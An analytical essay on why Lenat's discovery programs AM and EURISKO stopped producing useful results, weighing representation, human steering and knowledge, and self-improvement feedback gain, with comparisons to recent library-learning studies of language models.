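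His most direct statement about EURISKO's limits came three years after the move, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987). Lenat and Feigenbaum write that a program that starts out knowing little cannot be expected to learn much quickly, and that this is "what ultimately doomed AM and Eurisko". They compare the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They say that EURISKO had run for several thousand hours and that they had expected processor time to be the limit. Limited processor time would have slowed EURISKO, but their account suggests that it was reaching the end of its useful output.

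They support this with recollections rather than measurements. None of Lenat's papers on EURISKO plots useful steps against running time or records when the last useful step came in any field. By 1987 Lenat also had a reason to favour this explanation, because the case for Cyc depended on it. Someone may still be able to check it, since EURISKO's source code turned up in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death in 2023, according to the Alignment Forum.

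The 1987 paper also departs from Lenat's earlier view. By 1983, when he had a program that could write new heuristics, he had decided that a suitable representation was "even more necessary" than new heuristics. Four years later, he and Feigenbaum wrote that they had hoped the limit would be the need to learn new representations, but it turned out to be the amount the program knew at the start.

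## The view that the language stops fitting what is searched

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown trace both AM's early success and its later decline to the language in which AM wrote its concepts. AM searched by making small changes to Lisp code. Short pieces of Lisp happen to express a good deal of elementary mathematics, so a small change to one useful concept often produced another. Such changes produced useful concepts less often as AM's definitions grew longer. On this view, the hit rate would have fallen even if AM's heuristics had stayed as good as they were at the start.

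### Short code and elementary mathematics

Lenat's example is AM's definition of a set of sets, a few lines of Lisp that checked whether a thing was a set and whether each of its members was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM made the change without first checking that the new code defined anything, and looked for examples later. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp predicates, and that its success now looked "much more like a fluke". He gave much of the credit to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and to the logician Alonzo Church. He also thought AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because AM had started with bags, which are the natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum or a product.

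The definitions of AM's later concepts grew from a couple of lines to half a page, but its operations for combining and changing code stayed the same, and fewer of the results made sense. The problem was worse for heuristics from the beginning because they had page-long IF and THEN parts. Lenat describes the problem as a mismatch of grain, since operations that work well on two-line pieces of code are of little use when a concept consists of three enormous pieces.

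Lenat's remedy was to look through the IF and THEN parts for code that kept recurring and give it a slot of its own. For example, many rules printed a message near the end, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. He could also shorten the commands, because the slot's definition now contained their common details. He, and later EURISKO, repeated this until no general IF or THEN part was left. With entries of about 3 lines instead of 60, the old operations again produced what Lenat calls a high percentage of winners.

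Slots also gave the program information about how their entries would behave. For example, every entry in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts created new units, usually by copying an old unit with some changes, and took about ten seconds per unit. A heuristic can use this information to change an entry sensibly, which it can hardly ever do with a large block of code when it has no such information. When EURISKO worked on Lisp, it succeeded only with functions that Lenat had divided into slots in this way.

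Lenat later listed four things that might have kept AM going: new operations for changing code, new heuristics, a new set of slots or programming primitives, and a human expert to work with. He did not consider changing the slots until 1979, but by 1983 he thought new slots and human help were more powerful remedies than the new heuristics he had built EURISKO to find.

### What a new word is worth

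Longer expressions are much harder to find by random search. Suppose a language has 20 primitive words, and a useful concept takes four of them to express. There are 20⁴ = 160,000 four-word expressions, so a program that picks words at random finds the concept about once in 160,000 tries. Each additional word multiplies that number by 20. Now suppose the program has named the two pairs of words that make up the concept. The vocabulary grows to 22, but the concept takes only two words, and there are only 22² = 484 two-word expressions. If the program instead adds 100 unrelated names, the concept still takes four words, now chosen from 120, so there are about 207 million possible expressions.

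| Vocabulary | Words needed | Expressions of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primitives | 4 | 160,000 |
| 20 primitives, 1 useful name | 3 | 9,261 |
| 20 primitives, 2 useful names | 2 | 484 |
| 20 primitives, 2 useful and 98 useless names | 2 | 14,400 |
| 20 primitives, 100 useless names | 4 | 207,360,000 |

A program can therefore add many useless names and still have a smaller search, as long as it also has the useful ones. With the two useful names, it could add 378 useless ones before the search became as large as it was with the 20 primitives alone.

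AM usually edited existing definitions instead of writing them from scratch, but longer definitions are also harder to edit. With 20 words to choose from, there are 76 ways to change one word of a four-word expression and 760 ways for a forty-word expression. Sometimes a sensible change requires changing two words together, as in the step from sets of sets to lists of lists. There are 2,166 ways to change two words of the short expression and 281,580 ways for the long one, which is 130 times as many.

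Good names reduce the slowdown but don't end it. Suppose a program starts with 20 words and adds 100 names at each level of discovery, and its next useful concept is always a pair of words it already has. It has 14,400 pairs to search after the first level and about a million after the tenth. Without names, the length of the useful expression would double at each level, and by the third level the program would be searching 25.6 billion eight-word expressions. To avoid the remaining slowdown, a program with names would have to delete some of them or exclude irrelevant ones from each search.

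### Haase, Cyrano and closure

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, reimplemented EURISKO in a program named Cyrano, and his prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, accepts Lenat and Brown's account but calls it "only part of the story". He notes that AM's first definition of multiplication was one syntactic step from its starting concepts and divisors-of was only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. In his view, AM's real achievement was to define numbers and primes and then build on them. He thinks AM's success and its decline depended at least as much on how it extended its vocabulary as on the language it started with.

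In a second paper with the main title *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) puts this in terms of the number of possible definitions. If a program has n concepts and an operation that combines r of them, using the operation once gives at most nʳ new definitions, which is a polynomial in n. A program with 20 concepts and one operation on pairs could list all 400 and would then be finished. To go further, it has to use its results as inputs, a property called closure. If it keeps everything, the second round has 420² = 176,400 pairs and the third has about 31 billion. Closure therefore removes the limit on how many definitions the program can reach, but the program then needs heuristics to choose a tiny share of them.

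Most of AM's operations had closure, but Haase found an important exception in Canonize, the operation that took AM from collections to numbers. Canonize took two relations, one looser than the other, and could handle the looser one only if it came from a simple change to a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering elements. "Same size" met this condition, but the result, a bag of identical Ts, had almost none of the structure that Canonize looked for. The relation "leaves the same remainder when divided by 3", which groups 1, 4 and 7 together, is looser than equality and would be a good route to modular arithmetic, but Canonize could not recognise it because it does not come from a simple change to a list. Haase concluded that Canonize's first success had made it obsolete, and AM used it only once.

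AM also never recorded that "same size" sorts collections into classes. It had only the standard bags, and Lenat supplied the link to the classes when he named the bags Numbers. The operation that replaces Canonize in Cyrano creates the classes themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements. It also carries existing operations over to them, so that joining two lists becomes adding two numbers. The classes are ordinary concepts in Cyrano, and the operation can be used on them again. Haase expected this to lead to modular numbers, fractions and vectors, but Cyrano had not yet produced them in 1987. He had only begun to work out how Cyrano should choose among the concepts it could form. One early rule rejected groupings whose classes were so large that they distinguished very little.

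Haase's argument explains why AM could not repeat its most important step, but not the rest of the decline. Composition had the strongest form of closure, yet it produced the worthless concepts at the end of AM's best run. Closure guarantees a supply of candidates but not their quality. Haase acknowledged that most of the concepts such a program could form would be dead ends, and that it would eventually have to revise its own heuristics as its vocabulary grew, which had been Lenat's idea for EURISKO.

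### The vocabulary gap

Cao and Yang (2026) make the same argument about language models in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. They describe a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts and keeping them in use. They think current systems are good at combining the concepts they have but rarely add one, like "number" or "entropy", that changes what a search can express. They also describe a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging a new concept before its uses are known.

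They also define when a new word is useful for a family of tasks and a limited search budget. The word must shorten the solutions by more in total than its definition adds, and it must bring some tasks within the budget that were out of reach before. In the example with 20 primitives, defining a name for a pair takes two words and each use saves one, so the name gives a net saving from the third use. With a budget of 1,000 candidates, the program can search all 484 two-word expressions but only a small part of the 160,000 four-word ones, so the two names bring the concept within reach.

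Cao and Yang's first test makes more sense if it counts only the tasks that were solvable without the new word. They treat a solution that the program cannot find within its budget as infinitely long. If a new word makes such a task solvable, and every task in the family is now solvable, the saving is infinite and the word passes the test however long its definition is.

Cao and Yang also rank systems on four levels, partly by how far the systems can change their own vocabulary. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. Cao and Yang put it on the second-lowest level because people supply its language and its evaluator. DreamCoder, a program from 2021, is one level higher. It solves small programming tasks, turns code fragments that recur in the solutions into library functions, and uses those functions to solve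 further tasks. This extends its own language, but only within a formal language and a set of tasks that its designers chose. In July 2026 Cao and Yang placed no system on the top level. They based the ranking on their reading of how each system works and report no experiments.

It is also unclear how much an expression's length affects a language model's chance of finding it. AM could not estimate which pieces of code were likely to be useful, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can often produce a long, correct function in one attempt. If it assigns each of four words a probability of one half, it writes the whole expression once in 16 tries instead of once in 160,000. A good name would still help with ideas to which the model assigns a low probability, but it would add little where the model already writes long code easily.

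### Whether programs reuse what they store

Some systems built on language models store pieces of their own work, such as functions or lemmas, for use in later tasks. Researchers call this library learning, and it allows a fairly direct test of the view. If new words make a search easier, these systems should reuse what they store and do better because of it.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines two such systems with reported gains in accuracy. LEGO-Prover, which writes formal mathematical proofs, had learned and stored more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful attempts. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. TroVE, which writes Python programs to solve mathematics problems, stored 15 helper functions over 3,201 test questions. It reused two of them, including a test for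 prime numbers, in a total of three correct answers.

The researchers then prevented the systems from reusing anything. On 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when it could not share lemmas between them. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested. The researchers suggest the systems had improved for other reasons, such as retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote among several answers.

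LEGO-Prover might still have been adapting its lemmas instead of copying them. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of each lemma survived in the finished proofs. Lemmas in the prover's prompts left traces in single proofs, but they were no more likely to leave traces in two different proofs than lemmas the prover had never been shown, which suggests they were too specific to reuse. The library also added a lot of computing. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent of a sample of problems, against 23.1 per cent for a simpler method given the same number of attempts, but each of its attempts used about six times as much computing. With equal computing, LEGO-Prover solved only 23.8 per cent, and its advantage almost disappeared.

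These results show that a system can store code without acquiring a useful vocabulary. In terms of the table above, LEGO-Prover was mostly adding useless names. However, the language models in these tests are now old, and the problems may have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that TroVE's questions were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered most of what the questions had in common.

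Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) designed the 126 tasks in *SkillCraft* to have repeated parts, such as analysing five code repositories in the same way, and let agents save a sequence of steps as a "skill". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 114 tasks with skills and 109 without them. On the tasks it completed both ways, it used 79 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) when it had skills. So language models can reuse their own code when a task clearly calls for it. But skills that called other skills were often less reliable than simple ones, because errors spread from one to the next and were harder to fix. This is a problem for Haase's remedy, which depends on a program repeatedly building on its own results.

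Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, provide a harder test, because their later tasks were not simply repeats of earlier ones. Language models wrote programs to control robots in 330 simulated tasks. In some runs, a model kept a library of code and notes from one task to the next. In others, it started every task with an empty library but had the same amount of time. The benefit depended on how well the model did without a library:

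| Success without a library | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|
| Below 30 per cent | 3.0 percentage points |
| 30 to 80 per cent | 12.0 percentage points |
| Above 80 per cent | 0.9 percentage points |

The weakest models saved few useful skills and rarely called them, and the strongest had little left to gain. For models in between, a stored skill could make a great difference. Kimi-k3, for example, had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, its program gripped the banana at the wrong angle and failed all ten tests. With a library, its program called a skill saved from an earlier banana task, which finds the banana's long axis and grips across it, and passed all ten. This is close to what Cao and Yang mean by bringing a task within reach.

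The contents of the library mattered as much as having one. On the hardest set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time without a library, 42.4 per cent with its own, and 60.6 per cent with one written by another model. Wang and colleagues note that a library can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Studies of other kinds of agent have found similar results. A case study in *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that curated skills worked better than skills agents generated themselves. *Skill-Pro* (2026) reports that several memory systems rarely reuse what they store because it consists of redundant records of past episodes, and that a system built around reusable procedures does better.

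These experiments support the idea that the right words make a search easier, and that programs often store the wrong ones. They provide less evidence about stalls, because the robot experiment compares tasks with and without a library and does not show whether a growing library can help a very long search keep finding useful steps.

### Whether the explanation fits AM and EURISKO

Lenat calls his own use of the argument "admittedly circular". He drew up conditions for automated discovery, including a language that suits the field, by studying where AM and EURISKO succeeded and failed. He then used the conditions to explain those same successes and failures. He wrote that only work in new fields and deeper work in the old ones could test the conditions. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later complained in a Usenet post that AM was a "methodological failure"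 because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

AM's record cannot settle the question, because its later concepts had longer definitions but were also further from the starting concepts and had fewer heuristics of their own. A direct test would be to rewrite the later concepts in a shorter form, leave the heuristics unchanged and check whether the hit rate recovered. Lenat did something similar when he divided EURISKO's heuristics into slots, but he also changed much else about the program during those six years. He reports the average size of the entries before and after, but not the hit rates.

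AM could keep a definition short by referring to another concept by name, as the definition of a set of sets refers to sets. Lenat does not explain why AM's definitions still grew so long. One possible reason is that a name hides the code behind it, and an operation that changes part of a definition needs access to that part. AM may therefore have been unable to keep its definitions short and still change them.

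EURISKO is a harder case for the view, because it could add new kinds of slot but, by Lenat's later account, failed to keep learning. Someone who holds the view could reply that EURISKO added too few. It found seven useful kinds in 500 hours of mathematics, and four applied only to heuristics. Three of the four were for handling new functions that turned out to be constant, to return their input unchanged, or to be the same as the function they came from. Lenat says EURISKO rarely created slots for the concepts of a particular field, although he thought creating them was one of the most important things it could do in the long run.

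Another possible reply is that new slots were often the wrong kind of addition. When EURISKO replaced the list of a device's parts with separate lists of gates, wires and so on, each list became shorter and easier to work with. But this did not give EURISKO a name for a useful arrangement of gates and wires, which would shorten the description of the next circuit. In the example with 20 primitives, naming pairs makes the search smaller, while sorting the primitives into groups helps only if the program also knows which group to choose from.

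Both replies are reasonable, but they make the view hard to refute, since one could blame any slowdown on a language that had not changed enough or had changed in the wrong way. Testing the view requires a measure of how well the language fits that does not depend on the hit rate, and the length of the entries is an obvious choice. If EURISKO's entries stayed at about three lines while useful steps became rare, long code was not the cause. If the entries grew again, as AM's definitions had, Lenat and Brown's explanation would look much stronger. But Lenat's 1983 paper reports only the overall fall in length, from a time when the program was still doing well.

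## The view that human judgement and knowledge were doing the work

AM and EURISKO never worked entirely alone. Lenat chose their starting concepts, watched them run and decided afterwards which results mattered. So perhaps many of the useful steps were his, and the programs' own hit rates were lower than they looked. From 1987 Lenat gave a different explanation, that the programs could make discoveries but knew too little about the world to keep making them. The two claims are easy to confuse because both say the programs lacked something people have. But if Lenat supplied the useful steps, the programs never had the ability that later seemed to fade, whereas if they lacked broad knowledge, they had the ability and ran out of material to use it on.

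### Ritchie and Hanna's critique of AM

Even sympathetic readers found it hard to tell from Lenat's papers what his programs did. Bobrow, a colleague at Xerox, told him in an email titled *Your Paper on Heuristics* (1981) that a draft "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results". ARPA was the Pentagon agency that funded much of the field.

The British researchers Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made the complaint publicly and in detail in *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984). They argued that researchers were building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied. Readers would accept a published theory because the program presented with it worked, even though the program might work in quite a different way. Ritchie and Hanna suspected that some authors played down this difference or even hid it. They used AM as their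 example. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed their article just before a reply by Lenat and Brown, which was a longer version of the paper that traced AM's success to Lisp.

Several of the gaps Ritchie and Hanna found concern how AM ran its rules. According to the thesis, AM's whole control structure was to take the top task from the agenda and try to carry it out. But the appendix also lists "Suggest" rules, which propose new tasks, and the thesis does not make clear when AM ran them. Ritchie and Hanna had to guess, and Lenat confirmed their guess. He had kept these rules in a separate list, and AM ran all of them whenever the priority of its top task fell below a threshold. Other rules begin with conditions such as "after trying to", which AM could test only if it remembered what it had already tried. Lenat replied that AM kept a trace of its work on each task and went through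 the relevant rules twice.

The thesis also presents the heuristics as separate rules, though Lenat acknowledged that some were combined in the code. Three rules for finding examples, for instance, might be a single large piece of Lisp. Counted by pieces of code, AM had about 150 rules instead of 243, and some were very large. This matters for measuring what each heuristic contributed, but it does not suggest that Lenat was doing AM's work.

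Ritchie and Hanna's objection to the wording of the rules is more serious. As published, rule 218 applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", and rule 129 replaces a value with one that is "very similar". Neither rule defines similarity, so some unpublished code must have determined what counted as similar. If Lenat wrote that code with a particular discovery in mind, the discovery was partly his. Ritchie and Hanna concluded that much of the program's real work might have taken place in procedures that the thesis never explains.

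Lenat conceded that he had not described these rules in enough detail, though he denied hiding anything about mathematics. AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming, and he said that its ability to write and test tiny Lisp programs was a basic source of its power. When the thesis called a piece of code a "hack", he meant knowledge about Interlisp, the version of Lisp he used. Lenat and Brown sort the criticisms into four categories, of which miscommunications were the most common and omitted heuristics the most serious. The Paraprogramming Dispatches blog post *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* also attributes some of the later criticism to the informal pseudocode in the thesis. But a reader with only the thesis could not have told a miscommunication from a hidden rule. Lenat also conceded that some of AM's ability came from knowledge about code that the published heuristics leave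 out.

### Whether the user steered AM

AM's rule 2 raised the priority of any task about a concept that the user had recently mentioned. When Lenat named a concept "Primes", he may therefore have raised the priority of tasks about it. He had reason to name it in the best run, since he knew what primes were and how much mathematics depends on them.

Steering of this kind probably made little difference to what AM found, since in Lenat's experiments even picking at random from the top tasks mainly slowed it down. The faster procedures he supplied for factorisation and divisors may have mattered more. AM gave each task a time limit, so with a slow procedure it could have run out of time before it had enough examples to detect a pattern.

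Naming also affected how people judged the results. AM represented numbers as bags of identical symbols, but a reader who sees the word "Numbers" may credit the program with everything that people know about numbers. Lenat and Brown accept that there is a real question about where the meaning of AM's concepts lies. Someone who looks through enough short Lisp functions will recognise some as important mathematics, whether or not the program can distinguish them from the rest.

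The Cyrano prototype, which matched about half of AM's reported performance, provides some independent evidence. Haase built it almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and EURISKO, so its results cannot have depended on Lenat's live help or on code that only he had. The shortfall could reflect omitted heuristics, but it could also have ordinary causes, such as bugs or lack of time.

There is also evidence that AM's early discoveries needed little judgement. *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987) describes work by Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who applied a set of operators by brute force. The operators produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squaring, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms, among other functions. Dietterich hypothesised that AM's operators generated a space so dense in interesting concepts that even a crude search would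 find many of them.

If Dietterich was right, Lenat did not need to steer AM once it was running. But Lenat had chosen the operators and starting concepts, and someone who already knows arithmetic can choose ones from which arithmetic is easy to reach. Dietterich's post also omits the number of worthless functions that Shen's operators produced, so their hit rate can't be compared with AM's. Dietterich's hypothesis would also help explain the decline if the dense region was small and AM left it.

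### Lenat's share of EURISKO's work

Lenat acknowledged that he had helped EURISKO win the fleet game. In his regular reviews, he deleted heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, but added that neither could have won alone.

The 60/40 split is hard to interpret. If neither Lenat nor EURISKO could have won alone, removing either would have lost the whole win, so there is no basis for any particular split. Lenat's description of who did what is more informative. He said EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them. He recognised the significance of the rest, and sometimes noticed a faulty rule that the program would have taken a very long time to correct. So EURISKO proposed the designs and rules, while Lenat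 and the battle simulator shared the work of evaluating them.

That could still be a large contribution, since a review about every 12 hours adds up to more than 100 reviews over the time EURISKO spent on the game. Suppose a program writes ten new rules between reviews, two of which are good, and divides its time equally among all its rules. The table shows how much of its time goes to good rules in the tenth period.

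| What happens to bad rules after each period | Good rules | Bad rules | Time spent on good rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody removes any | 20 | 80 | 20 per cent |
| The program's own ratings remove half | 20 | about 16 | 56 per cent |
| A person removes them all | 20 | 8 | 71 per cent |

The person in this example proposes no rules, but removing bad ones more than triples the time spent on good ones. The person helps much less if the program's own ratings already catch half the bad rules. EURISKO had its own ratings, but nobody has published a comparison of its performance with and without Lenat's reviews, so we can't tell from his estimate how far the hit rate would have fallen without him.

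EURISKO could also have units that described particular people, and Lenat notes that a user's interests could affect which topics and tasks the program chose. This makes sense in an assistant, but it makes the program's judgement harder to separate from the user's.

Outsiders have been more sceptical. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the program was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a later post there, thinks Lenat probably won the tournament himself and used EURISKO for simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Neither offers evidence from the program itself. For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could have, because he kept the code to himself and later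 said he had no copy.

### The recovered source code

The code was found in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In his thesis, Lenat had invited readers to "steal AM" and listed the names of its files. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how a search for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. It held AM, EURISKO and files related to *Traveller*. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive.

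EURISKO was soon running again on Medley Interlisp, a programming system from the period that volunteers have been working to restore for modern computers (Sengul, 2024). According to White_Flame, a user called seveno4 loaded EURISKO into it "with almost no changes". The user also published instructions for compiling the program, starting it and controlling how much it prints, but they include no discoveries. No published rerun seems to reproduce EURISKO's results in mathematics, its winning fleets or its chip designs, and no analysis from 2024 to 2026 appears to have settled the dispute over AM or Lenat's share of the credit. The revival does show that EURISKO was a real program and that other people can now test it.

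Someone could answer some of Ritchie and Hanna's questions by reading the AM files, without running them. They could look up what "structurally similar" meant in practice and count how many rules were separate pieces of code. But white-flame, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, dates these files to about a year after the thesis, and Lenat said the location of the Suggest rules changed from month to month. The files may therefore differ from the program that produced the best run. Stanford's library also holds Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975), a printout from December of that year. A rule that appears in both versions was probably in the program when Lenat wrote the thesis.

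Testing EURISKO's independence would take more care because the recovered files may contain heuristics that survived Lenat's reviews. A good result today could therefore partly reflect his judgement. EURISKO's record of who created each unit should help separate his rules from the program's. A researcher could delete the machine-written rules, run EURISKO again from what remained, and compare runs in which a person reviews the new rules with runs in which nobody does. If the hit rate were about as high without a reviewer, the claim that EURISKO's success depended on Lenat would be much weaker.

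### Cyc as the remedy for too little knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum, quoted by Dietterich, write that the programs had needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality", meaning the things nearly everyone knows and nobody bothers to write down, such as that people cannot be in two places at once. Cyc was the attempt to supply this knowledge, and White_Flame says that Lenat originally meant it to assist EURISKO's search.

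Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that broad knowledge helps in unfamiliar situations in two ways. A program can fall back on more general knowledge when its specific rules fail, and it can draw analogies with distant fields. For example, a program with knowledge of both wars and diseases might use the tactic of surrounding an enemy as a model for containing an infection. EURISKO worked in eight fields, which gives only 28 pairs to compare. A program that covered 1,000 fields would have 499,500 pairs. Most of the comparisons would be useless, so the program would also need knowledge of which ones were worth making.

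They planned to write the knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn mainly by reading. Once it approached the limits of what people knew, it would make discoveries of its own. They expected learning to speed up as Cyc's knowledge grew, because a learner can most easily take in what is close to something it already knows. This implies a threshold of knowledge below which a search dies out and above which it keeps itself going, which is a stronger claim than that a better-informed program starts from a better position.

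Cyc did not provide the test they had hoped for. Lenat and his company, Cycorp, worked on it for the rest of his life, and it grew to tens of millions of handwritten statements. But it never learned most of what it knew by reading, nor did it become known for making discoveries. Someone who accepts the diagnosis could say that Cyc still knew too little, or that it held its knowledge in the wrong form. The physicist Stephen Wolfram leans towards the second explanation. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he emphasises the need for frameworks beyond logic alone to represent the world and reason about it.

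Dietterich also objected that AM succeeded without any knowledge of the wider world, so such knowledge must be irrelevant. This is fair for AM's early discoveries, but Lenat and Feigenbaum were trying to explain why AM stopped, and a program can need knowledge later that it did not need at first. EURISKO is a better counterexample, since it designed winning fleets with handwritten knowledge of the game and no general knowledge of war. But the simulator could provide answers that the program could not, so the program may have needed less knowledge of its own.

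### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the diagnosis in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, as part of a longer debate over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and said Lenat had made it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied with *I Heart CYC*.

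Hanson thought Lenat was reasonable to conclude from EURISKO that researchers overrate architecture, the basic design of a system. On this view, programs learn slowly because they know so little, and researchers make things worse by starting every project from scratch. Hanson argued that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. He accepted that Cyc's builders might have made poor design choices, such as relying on a language close to logic. But he thought they had collected a remarkably large and broad body of knowledge, which the builders of a better-designed system would want to import. He also thought that if knowledge matters more than architecture, a program is less likely to leap ahead through a clever change to its own design.

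Yudkowsky denied that Cyc contained much knowledge. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and see what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would play as well as before. Cyc could perhaps still count and check some simple sets of axioms, but he thought everything it seemed to know about the real world came from readers who understood the English names. He also listed abilities Cyc lacked, including reasoning with probabilities, sensing and acting. He thought EURISKO had stalled because its improvements led to too few further improvements.

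The renaming test is a good way to catch the mistake of reading too much into AM's name "Numbers". AM would pass much of the test, because it could multiply its bags and find their divisors whatever anyone called them. Cyc is harder to judge. A statement that one meaningless symbol is a kind of another conveys almost nothing by itself, but millions of connected statements might restrict what the symbols could mean. If a fixed code replaced every word in a language model's training text, the model could still learn the same patterns. So a program can learn a good deal from relations between symbols, but it is unclear whether Cyc had enough of them and could use them.

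Hanson's appeal to Lenat's experience is not very strong either, because Lenat had earlier blamed a lack of new heuristics, and then a poor fit between language and subject. He knew his programs better than anyone, but he had not run the experiments needed to tell these explanations apart. Yudkowsky's criticism, even if correct, concerns Cyc as a remedy. A search can fail for lack of knowledge even if writing statements by hand is a poor way to supply it.

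### What the two claims predict

If the results of AM and EURISKO depended on Lenat's judgement, removing him should lower the hit rate, even at the start of a run when good candidates are plentiful. If a lack of broad knowledge limited the programs, a proposer with that knowledge should make much more progress than they did, with nobody reviewing its work. The two predictions overlap because Lenat used his own knowledge of the world to delete bad rules. A well-informed program might do better because it proposes better candidates or because it can replace the reviewer. Finding out which would require changing the proposer and the reviewer separately.

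Language models make such experiments possible, since they contain far more general knowledge than Lenat could give EURISKO. But AM's own task would no longer be a fair test, because a model trained on text about primes and Goldbach's conjecture can reproduce both without rediscovering them. The program would have to search for results that are not in the model's training data, and run long enough to show whether it keeps making useful steps. If it went much further than EURISKO and then stalled, that would support the claim that knowledge helps, but not the idea of a threshold beyond which the search sustains itself.

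## The view that each improvement brings too little further improvement

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that a program with enough knowledge would keep its own learning going. Yudkowsky also believed in a threshold, but thought it depended on how much further improvement each improvement brings. If each improvement leads to less than one more of the same size, the program gradually stops improving, even if it can rewrite all its rules. Economists have a similar account of research in general, but it predicts a different kind of stall.

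### Yudkowsky's account of EURISKO

In 2008 Yudkowsky called EURISKO more recursive than either people or natural selection, because its heuristics could change one another. It still stalled, which did not surprise him. EURISKO changed its heuristics either blindly, as evolution does, or by following simple rules, so it searched a huge number of possibilities slowly. It lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. As a result, its improvements did not lead to enough new ones.

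He wrote k for the strength of this effect. The symbol comes from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. In a self-improving program, k is the feedback gain, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes.

Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose someone writes such a compiler in the language it compiles, then uses it to compile itself. The new compiler runs faster, but it normally applies the same optimisations as the old one. Compiling it again therefore produces an identical copy, and the improvement stops after one step.

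The exception is a compiler that has more possible optimisations to try than time to try them. A faster version gets through more of them before time runs out. Say the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and assume that 20 per cent more searching finds 20 per cent more speed-up. The second round then adds 20 per cent of 20, which is 4 points, and the third adds 20 per cent of 4, which is 0.8. The total gain goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent. Here k is 0.2, and the sum never passes

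20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25 per cent.

When k is below 1, a first gain of g leads to a total gain of g / (1 − k). When k is 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. When k is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The table shows the total gain when the first round adds 20 percentage points.

| Feedback gain k | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
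|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 191 | 1,268 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | none |
| 1.01 | 209 | 3,410 | none |

When k is near the threshold, a small change in it makes an enormous difference in the long run but hardly any at first. After ten rounds, a search with k = 0.99, which will approach a ceiling, is only 18 points behind one that will keep accelerating indefinitely.

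A constant k below 1 therefore limits the total gain. The compiler approaches its limit in ever smaller steps, but heuristics come in whole numbers. If five new heuristics lead to one more on average, that one will probably lead to none. With k below 1, a program like EURISKO eventually stops producing useful output.

Nobody measured k for EURISKO, but its work in mathematics allows a crude guess. It started with 50 general heuristics and found 11 valuable new ones in 500 hours. If each heuristic leads to k new ones on average, and EURISKO had found all it ever would, then the total of 61 equals 50 / (1 − k), so k is about 0.18. The true value would be higher if the program had more to find. The calculation also assumes that all heuristics are equally productive.

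### Research that gets harder

Only the last round's gain drives the compiler. In most fields, people keep doing research whether or not the last discovery helped them, so progress can continue with little or no feedback. But later discoveries tend to take more work. The best-known evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) summarises their finding as rising research effort and declining research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. If a field doubles its researchers and improves no faster, each researcher contributes half as much to its growth as before.

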